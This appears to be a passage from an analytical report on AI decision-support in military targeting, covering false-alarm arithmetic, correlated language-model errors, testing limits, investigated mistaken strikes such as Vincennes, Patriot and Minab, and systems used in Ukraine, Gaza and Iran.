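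The result applies directly to detention. Pollanen puts the ratio for current court tools at roughly 2 to 6. If 3% of detainees would commit violence after release, even a ratio of 6 means that about 84% of "high risk" labels are wrong. Close surveillance can add to these errors, because harmless people in a heavily policed area accumulate more arrests and other recorded risk factors. Pollanen's proof uses a simplified model that counts these risk factors, and the data concern American defendants, but an occupying army's checkpoint records could plausibly have the same flaw.

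Searching a city for individuals is harder still. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that flags become unreliable once software is expected to flag about as many people wrongly as correctly. In a city of a million people with 100 fighters, software that detects 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 fighters and about 10,000 other people. Requiring more matching attributes before flagging someone quickly reduces the number of people wrongly flagged, but past a certain point the software also misses many of the fighters.

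False alarms have been a problem in cyber defence for decades. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion-detection software needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still lacks a clear idea of what "low" means. If a network handles a million events a day and ten are hostile, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand produces about a thousand false alarms a day. Defenders can investigate an alert before they act, so a false alarm wastes their time but is rarely fatal, though it is more dangerous if used as grounds for a counterattack.

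The base-rate argument applies only when targets are rare. Near a front line, where perhaps half the vehicles are military, the same classifier would be right about 95% of the time. Moving a system from the front to a city can therefore make its nominations much less reliable even if its error rates don't change. Analysts can also raise the base rate by narrowing the search first, for example to buildings that were the source of intercepted military radio traffic.

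The calculation can't show how often real nominations are wrong, because armed forces rarely publish the inputs. A newsletter article, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, gives one of the few published accuracy figures. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. Those tests are some years old, and they don't give the false alarm rate on civilian objects, which is needed to calculate what share of nominations was correct.

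### When a second check helps

A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct nominations in the first example from 15% to about 77%, provided that its errors were independent of the first check's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 true nominations and about 25 of the 495 false ones, but miss nine more targets. If the second check instead repeated every error of the first, the list wouldn't change and 15% would still be correct.

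A second check that is only partly independent of the first can still leave most nominations false. If it wrongly confirms half of the false nominations, 81 true ones and about 248 false ones remain, so only about 25% are correct.

A second language model may miss the first one's errors because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The result held without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's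 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Better models may not fix this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased.

None of these studies tested military software, and a radar and a camera may well fail for different reasons. The evidence is most relevant to a headquarters that uses a second chatbot to check the first one's forecast. A patrol that can see who goes in and out of the farmhouse would be a better check than a second chatbot.

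### What testing can establish

To have 95% confidence that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time, an army needs about 3,000 trials with no failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs. The first figure follows from the chance of completing n trials without a failure if the true failure rate were exactly 0.1%. That chance is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. Three thousand video frames of one tank on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If the army wants the same assurance for every combination of five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three degrees of camouflage, it needs 60 sets of 3,000 trials, or 180,000 in total. That is expensive but conceivable for an image classifier. Pavlin, the Thales scientist on the panel that Woodcock recorded, used the same standard of 99.9%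 correctness to explain why software that selects actions is so hard to test.

There are no trials from which to measure the reliability of campaign advice. If historians found 50 comparable campaigns and the software gave good advice on every one, that would show only that its failure rate was below about 6%. Even this would be doubtful, because accounts of those campaigns are probably in the training data of any language model. Nobody could be sure which advice was good, either, because a sound plan can fail through bad luck and no one learns what would have happened under a plan the commander rejected.

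Developers can simulate thousands of campaigns, but these test the AI's advice against the simulator's assumptions about how the enemy behaves. As CSET points out, simulated data are useful only to the extent that they represent reality, which engineers can check for a missile but hardly at all for social decisions. Software that wins thousands of simulated campaigns might mostly have learned the simulator's quirks.

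Testers can still check parts of a plan. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action. Testers could check whether a plan from such a system gets trucks to a bridge in time, or whether it sends one battalion to two places at once. They couldn't check in the same way whether crossing the bridge would persuade the enemy to withdraw.

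The argument means vendors can't claim measured reliability for campaign advice from software, even if they have good results in image recognition. It doesn't show that human generals give better advice, since they haven't passed 3,000 trials either. A simulator that correctly predicted many real campaigns its builders hadn't seen would weaken the argument. A lower standard would also weaken it, because 29 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 10%. But 29 representative campaigns are more than anyone is likely to have, and a 10% chance of disastrous advice is a lot to accept in a war.

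### How errors pass from one component to the next

Test results for one component are a poor guide to the reliability of a system that combines several. For example, software might detect vehicles, identify their type, assign them to a unit, infer where the unit's headquarters is and forecast its attack. If each step is right 95% of the time when its input is correct, and a single mistake spoils the result, the forecast is sound only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten such steps, the figure is 60%.

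Uncertainty can also get lost between components, as when the 85% was left out of the farmhouse strike order, and the next component then treats a likely guess as a fact. Old records enter the chain in the same way. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links ageing databases to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A fusion platform can make an error look better supported than it is. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example flags a building, and two intelligence reports pass that flag to the platform. If the platform treats the reports as independent, it squares the likelihood ratio of 18 and displays 77% confidence. The correct probability is still 15%, because both reports repeat the same observation. Their provenance would show this.

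Pavlin told the panel that developers need to ask how an error in one component would spread through the system and whether the user could catch it. Another CSET brief, from 2023, considers how such errors could affect national leaders, where bad information could lead to unintended escalation. It argues that leaders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty about the adversary, but then face a new uncertainty about whether the AI has failed. The brief recommends using AI for narrow questions and having people interpret an adversary's intent.

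Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports a practical reason for the same restraint. Cropsey, an official working on the US Air Force's planned battle network, said people can check the results of narrow uses because they still have a fairly good intuition of what those results should look like.

Components can correct each other's errors instead of multiplying them. If a camera labels an aircraft as a truck, a radar track showing it moving at 800 kilometres an hour can correct the mistake. The argument that errors cascade assumes that later steps accept earlier results without checking. It is much weaker if each component passes on its uncertainty and a person with separate information checks the result before the next step. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* predicts that AI will increase the need for people in such roles, since military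 problems are seldom well defined and reliable data are sparse.

### Who acts on the shared picture

Merged data also change who can make a decision. A general who can see every platoon on a screen may start giving them orders directly. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, warns that an "omniscient operational picture" may tempt senior leaders to micromanage tactical actions. This would undermine mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The article traces the practice to nineteenth-century Prussia, where armies had become too spread out and fast-moving for one commander to direct the whole battle. If AI makes that possible, one of the original reasons to delegate no longer applies. The article cites a French Army observation that centralising digital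 tools can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative.

Centralisation also reduces reliability. The platoon leader may be able to see a building that the general sees only as a label on a screen. If the general overrides the platoon leader, the person best placed to catch a mistake no longer makes the decision, and one wrong entry in the shared picture can misdirect many units at once.

The same technology can support the opposite arrangement. A company commander with good software on a local device can analyse sensor data that previously went to a headquarters, and can keep working when the enemy jams communications. The article therefore argues that the effect depends on command culture, and that Western armies, with their tradition of delegation, are well placed to use AI to empower junior leaders. It relies on doctrine and historical argument, and does not compare units that have the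 tools with units that don't. It also says that many armed forces have struggled to adopt mission command, so its conclusion about Western armies seems a little too optimistic.

The worry about centralisation applies mainly when communications hold up and senior officers have time to follow small units. It would largely disappear in a war with heavy jamming, or in one so large that no general could watch every platoon. The hopeful reply depends on subordinates having the authority to depart from the software's recommendations. If headquarters logs every recommendation and asks junior officers to explain each departure, they may follow the software even when they can see it is wrong.

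## Investigated accidents and mistaken strikes

Investigators can sometimes trace how one wrong reading passed through a crew or staff and led to an attack. Four American cases are especially relevant. A warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and a missile strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

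The first three cases did not involve present-day AI. The warship's Aegis system and the Patriot followed rules that programmers had written, and in Kabul people watched ordinary drone video. These cases are still useful because people had to act on information that reached them through a machine. At Minab, US forces used an AI-enabled targeting platform, but its role in the mistake is disputed.

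### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. The crew fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but some of the crew had reported that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. One operator had also read a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Most likely, his equipment was still set to interrogate the area around the airfield after the airliner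 had left, and a military aircraft on the ground replied.

The crew therefore gave a wrong account of correct sensor data. Fogarty attributed this largely to stress and to the crew's unconscious tendency to make the data fit the attack they expected. The display also made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed the aircraft's position and heading, but operators had to read its altitude as a number on a small separate display. To tell whether it was climbing, they had to compare successive numbers in the middle of a battle.

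The crew had several ways to catch the error. They looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it, partly because it had left late. They sent radio warnings, but the airliner's pilots couldn't hear those on the military frequency and may not have realised that the others were meant for them. One officer said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain fired after hearing both this and repeated reports of a descending fighter.

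Fogarty recommended that the Navy improve how Aegis displayed altitude. The Navy also started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, to develop better displays and team training for crews in this position.

### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between the two accidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that he believed was targeting him, but nobody was hurt.

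In the Tornado case, the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the stored criteria. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found those criteria too broad for the missiles Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

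Two checks should have stopped the launch. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, but the Tornado's had probably failed, and the battery didn't have all the codes it needed. The battery also had no working link to its headquarters, where someone with a wider view might have recognised the aircraft. The board noted that the crew's training had focused on general types of threat and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

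In the F/A-18 case, the system misidentified the fighter as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how headquarters told a battery to ready its launchers. The order was not a decision to shoot, but the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough to fire the missiles.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Both make sense for a crew facing a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries observed friendly aircraft far more often than enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft, even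 a very small chance of misclassifying each one was likely to cause an accident eventually.

Commanders tightened firing procedures after the Tornado accident, and the Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the accidents for the US Army, put more weight on operators' expertise. He argued that an operator who learns only the routine steps cannot supervise an automated system, because supervising it means recognising when it is wrong.

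### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, a US team used drones to follow a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. The team had intelligence that Islamic State's Afghan branch would use such a car in another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He stopped at a building that the team linked to Islamic State, and he and his colleagues loaded containers that the team took for explosives but that probably held water. The team then fired a missile, which killed Ahmadi and nine others, including seven children.

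The video was accurate, and no software had labelled the car or the containers, but after the bombing an ordinary day's driving looked like preparation for an attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, attributed the error to communication failures and to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

The main check was to watch for civilians before firing. Said found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, although he thought a viewer could easily miss this in real time. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as a "red team" to challenge the team's conclusions. He also recommended better information sharing and a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

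The Pentagon later created new staff to reduce civilian harm, partly in response to Kabul and partly because of reporting on earlier strikes. Some worked in a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up at the direction of Congress in late 2022. Cuts to these staff became an issue again after Minab.

### The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab and the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school beside it. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to pick up their children, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

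Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

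The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and linked the strike to outdated targeting data. In April, investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which had carried out the strike. An official told CNN that the matter then needed more examination because the failures went back years.

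In October, The Straits Times reported that officials considered the report on the Iran school strike all but complete, but that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterms (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

The school building was once part of the Guard's base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it was fenced off, watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had its own website. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's target records, still coded the building as part of a military installation. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that code to create coordinates without checking whether the code was current.

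At least one analyst noticed the change in 2019, seven years before the strike. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The DIA is years late in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, so the change was never recorded where target developers would look.

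A CNN source said that a separate surveillance tool detected changes at the compound but that its findings never reached the database. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this was the same episode as the 2019 note or a second missed chance.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had set aside alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Three people familiar with the process told CNN about the alerts, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). The alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets. LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek summary of the same report, adds that a senior officer had to approve adding a flagged site to the strike list. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency".

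Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. This is a reasonable use of limited time if the main danger is missing a launcher that has moved. But it leaves fixed sites until last, and the use of a building can change, so a missile aimed using an old record may hit people who moved in after the record was made.

According to The New Indian Express, officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout the process. This seems to conflict with CNN's account, but both could be true, because an old record can still be correct. An officer might reasonably have assumed that a naval base from ten years ago was still a naval base, and so treated the alert as a paperwork problem, even though it was the only sign that anything needed checking.

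Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The proposed target passed reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders. These reviews offered little protection if each reviewer started from the same database entry.

A review of the underlying evidence might have caught the mistake. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out. Specialists can also compare old and new satellite images in detail, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether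 anyone asked for this. A letter to the defence secretary published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) nevertheless refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets".

Officials told Bloomberg that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

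The cuts made a useful check much less likely, although a full team might still have missed the error. If ten people had divided 1,000 targets over three twelve-hour days, each would have had about 22 minutes per target. That is probably enough time to look at a recent satellite image and search for a school's name, but only if the team reviewed every target and had no other work. One person working the same hours would have had about two minutes per target.

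A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a separate strike on Lamerd. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The alerts matter because a prosecutor would have to show what particular people knew. An officer who dismissed an alert knew that the record was old, but not necessarily that the building was a school.

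### What AI contributed at Minab

Maven, the Palantir platform that merges intelligence and helps staff plan strikes, was widely used during the campaign's opening days. The Washington Post reported that it generated and prioritised targets. Military Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Zee News, summarising Bloomberg, says that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

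None of this shows that software proposed the school as a target. The building had been labelled as military for years, so it could have reached the strike list without any AI. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently was not decisive in choosing targets. Former military officials told Semafor that people were at fault because they had given Maven outdated data.

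Pentagon investigators found that some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited by Bloomberg and reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that neither the quality of the data nor the detection of flawed intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software.

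Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. If Maven had no function for detecting stale records, missing one was not a malfunction. But staff who believed it had such a function may have checked records less carefully. This would be a less familiar form of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning as evidence that a record is sound.

According to CNN's sources, the targeting system did contain warnings about old intelligence, which this explanation does not account for. If the same people saw those warnings, they can't have been relying on the lack of one from Maven. Perhaps analysts trusted Maven while commanders dismissed the warnings, or perhaps the warnings appeared in software that Maven's users did not have open. The inquiry could settle this with records of what each reviewer saw and the training material they were given on what Maven checks.

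After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging but provides little evidence of how well the tools work. Evaluating them would require counting how many flagged targets were really civilian and how many civilian sites the tools passed as military.

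Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested a simpler check that would automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps. This could well have caught the error at Minab, because the school was openly active online. It would be less likely to identify a clinic in a private house or a shelter that opened last week. The check would also need a rule for how commanders must respond to a warning. Commanders reportedly overrode one set of warnings at the start of the war, and more accurate warnings would offer no more protection if commanders could override them for the same reason.

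### How the failures differ

| Failure | Where it occurred | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Minab | A current image or a search of public records |
| Misread display | Vincennes, and in a looser sense Kabul | A clear altitude trend on the ship; an outsider challenging the reading of the video |
| Excessive trust | Patriot, and reportedly Minab | Training on false alarms; a clear account of what the software does not check |
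| Bypassed warning | Reportedly Minab | A rule that a flagged record needs new evidence before approval |

How far people should trust a machine depends on the output and its purpose, and these cases don't support a general rule of trusting machines less. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have done better to doubt its software, which had to infer what kind of object was flying a certain path. That task leaves far more room for error than measuring whether an aircraft is climbing, which Aegis could do. Aegis showed the correct altitude, and the Vincennes crew would have done better to believe it. At Minab, following the reported alerts might have saved the school.

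Extra time helps only if people use it to find new evidence. The crew in the Tornado case had a minute, which was too short for much investigation, but the Kabul team had about eight hours and became more confident in its mistaken conclusion. Each stop Ahmadi made seemed to support the team's interpretation of the last, because the same people were interpreting all of them. A delay in Kabul would have been most useful if someone had used it to find out who owned the car or where its driver worked.

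At Minab, the military had seven years after the analyst's note to correct the database, and most of that time passed before the crisis began. The rush in February removed the last chances to catch the error, but connecting the two systems in 2020 would probably have made those chances unnecessary. Slowing down a strike doesn't have the same effect if reviewers spend the extra hours looking at the same outdated entry.

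Remedies also create other risks. Giving Patriot operators more control reduces the danger to friendly aircraft but slows the response to incoming missiles. Blocking every target with an old record would have protected the school, but it might also have blocked a large part of the target list, since CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old. A government at war will be reluctant to accept that. The objection is weaker when the target is a fixed building that poses no immediate threat, because staff can postpone the strike until someone has looked at a new image.

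### Why accidents are a poor measure of safety

Inquiries follow disasters, so they cannot establish how often similar decisions turn out well. The most important missing figure is how often AI-supported checks prevent harm. When software shows an analyst that a proposed target is a school and the analyst removes it from the target list, there is usually no inquiry because there are no casualties.

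Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains twelve civilian sites. Staff using software remove ten, but the other two are struck because people wrongly assumed that the software had checked everything. Investigators would correctly find excessive trust in the software, but they would not know how many sites the same staff would have removed without it. They could therefore reach the same findings whether the software increased or reduced the number of mistaken strikes. If the staff would have removed eleven sites without it, the software led to one additional strike, but if they would have removed only five, it prevented five.

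Some mistaken strikes also escape notice. If a missile destroys an empty building wrongly listed in the database as a barracks, nobody may ever correct the record. Minab attracted attention because many children died and journalists and researchers spent months on it. One known strike on a school among more than 1,000 targets therefore does not imply an error rate of one in a thousand.

The 2019 note looks conspicuous in hindsight, but analysts may have written thousands of notes about other buildings. If the system marked hundreds of records as old and nearly all were still correct, commanders would also have had some reason to regard an alert as routine. That would not justify skipping the check, because the possible harm was so great, but it would mean that the alerts needed to distinguish a school from an untouched barracks. CNN's sources did not say how many alerts there were or how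 many proved right.

People who explain an accident may have their own interests to protect. Palantir has a commercial interest in blaming the data, and officers have a professional interest in blaming software or a rushed political order. The same is true of official inquiries. The published American report on the Vincennes did not disclose that the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired, a fact that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time, acknowledged in 1992.

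Several news organisations received leaks about Minab that match on the old classification, the unconnected note and the staff cuts, so those points are fairly secure. The claim that personnel expected Maven to catch stale data comes mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and the inquiry's full text could strengthen or weaken it.

Better evidence about prevention would have to come from routine records. Armed forces could log every target that staff reject, with the reason and who or what raised the concern. A separate team could re-check a random sample of approved targets without seeing the original label. The sample would reveal errors that did not lead to disasters, and the log would show how often a software warning led someone to stop an attack.

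## Decision-support AI observed in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Reports from recent wars cover ordinary use as well as accidents, but most rely on officials' speeches, company demonstrations and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The levels of command below are approximate because several systems are used at more than one level.

| System | Takes in | Puts out | Main level |
|---|---|---|---|
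| Kropyva (Ukraine) | Enemy coordinates, drone footage, radar | Target locations and firing calculations for gunners | Tactical |
| Griselda (Ukraine) | Satellite and drone data, social media, news, hacked enemy databases | Processed intelligence | Tactical |
| Delta (Ukraine) | Reports from sensors and units | A live map of the battlefield | Tactical and operational |
| Gospel (Israel) | Surveillance data | Buildings proposed as targets | Operational |
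| Lavender (Israel) | Surveillance data on individuals | People marked as possible militants | Operational |
| Where's Daddy (Israel) | Locations of people on the target list | A signal that someone has gone home | Tactical |
| Maven Smart System (US) | 179 data sources in 2024, and more since | Labelled objects, ranked targets, strike options, written answers | Mainly operational |

### Ukrainian battlefield software

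Most of the Ukrainian software helps units share what they know about enemy positions. In Kropyva, an Android app built by volunteers in 2014, a scout enters a target's coordinates and the app sends them to the nearest artillery battery. Reportedly, 90–95% of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta does a similar job. With these tools, the person who proposes the target has often seen it. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish whether GIS Arta contains any AI, and some experts call it traditional software. Much of the speed gained with these tools may therefore come from good networking rather than AI.

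Griselda collects intelligence from a much wider range of sources. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, said information takes 28 seconds to get from the system to its users. That is too little time to check much, so someone must verify a tip from social media either before it enters the system or just before the gunners fire.

Delta works at a higher level, giving commanders maps that help them decide where to attack. Palantir also supplies software, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that it was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp has a commercial interest in this claim, and nobody has published a count that would test it. It could be true even if nearly all gunners use Kropyva, because one program may find the target and another direct the guns.

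Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, gave protecting civilians as a reason. He also said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. As the software improves, this second reason will weaken, and protecting civilians will be the only one of his two reasons left for keeping the operator.

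The Ukrainian reports contain little about civilian harm. Many civilians have left the front line, so the base rate of military targets there is high. Even less is known about Russian systems. Russian state media have described automated command systems called Acacia and Bylina, but Nadibaidze and colleagues found little about how Russian forces use such systems in Ukraine.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

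Israeli officers described the fighting in Gaza in May 2021 as the first AI war. The Gospel system gave recommendations to the research division of Military Intelligence, whose staff turned them into targets for the air force. For situation assessment, the Alchemist system warned unit commanders of possible attacks, and Depth of Wisdom mapped tunnels.

Israel used Gospel again after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and its forces struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. An Israeli colonel said that AI had for the first time let the military assemble new targets faster than it could attack them.

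Published claims about the increase in target production range from twelvefold to 730-fold. In 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then the Israeli military's chief of staff, said that his forces now identified as many targets in a month as they once had in a year, a twelvefold increase. Tech Brew cites a former chief of staff as saying that one system could produce about 100 targets per day, up from about 50 per year, a 730-fold increase. The larger figure may describe a peak and the smaller one an average, so quoting either without saying what it measures could mislead readers.

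The most detailed account of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military replied in a statement to the Guardian.

| | Officers' account | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A machine-learning system that rates how likely a person is to be a militant; it marked up to 37,000 people | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
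| Review | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must independently verify each target |
| Errors | About 10% of the people it marked | No figure |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander | An individual assessment of each strike, and no strike if the expected harm is excessive |

An officer quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that the target is a man might reveal that a militant has given his phone to his wife, but it can't reveal that the software has mistaken a male civil defence worker for a fighter.

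The 10% figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which commanders let officers rely on Lavender without examining the intelligence behind each name. Checking a sample is a reasonable way to estimate a system's overall accuracy, but it doesn't identify the errors in the rest of the list. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number could be higher, because officers said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom they didn't regard as militants. Checkers who used the same loose definition would have counted similar people as correct.

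The officers' 10% figure is the share of people marked by Lavender who were marked wrongly. Some later articles misstate this. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls the figure a "false positive rate", which would mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10% of all civilians in Gaza. That would be more than 200,000 people, several times the number on the reported list.

The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the military set out what its rules require and the officers described what they did. But that can't explain the disagreement about what Lavender is. The military said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. Yet in a talk in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group based on known members,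 though he said that people made the decisions. His talk makes the officers' description of the software more credible, but it isn't evidence of how long they spent on each name.

The reported casualty limits have some independent support. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. That was a maximum, and many strikes may have had much lower estimates of civilian deaths. Commanders chose the limit, and it would permit those deaths however accurate the software was.

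### Maven as deployed

The Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to analyse drone video. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than four million hours of video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the current platform, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Image classifiers search satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target, while blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. A user can confirm a label, select the target and compare ways to attack it by distance, fuel and time, and the software ranks these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

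Maven's built-in language model has been Claude, although its maker, Anthropic, and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the terms of use. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary English, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, and use it to develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency that supplied Maven's image recognition said language models had made targeting five times faster, after image recognition had already made it ten times faster. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but the claim means little without knowing which steps the official timed.

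Maven's users range from corps staffs to theatre commands and the Joint Staff in Washington. CSIS estimates that there are roughly 80,000 of them, based on Palantir's own claim about growth. CSIS also states that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is much stronger for speed than for rigour.

The evidence that a small team can process many targets with decision-support AI comes mainly from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. In these exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people reportedly matched the output of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises are weaker evidence about mistakes, because nobody is killed when a team in an exercise wrongly approves a target such as a school.

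### The first day in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets during the preparations, with coordinates and a ranking, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. "Generated" could mean that the software found new sites or retrieved old ones from a database. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

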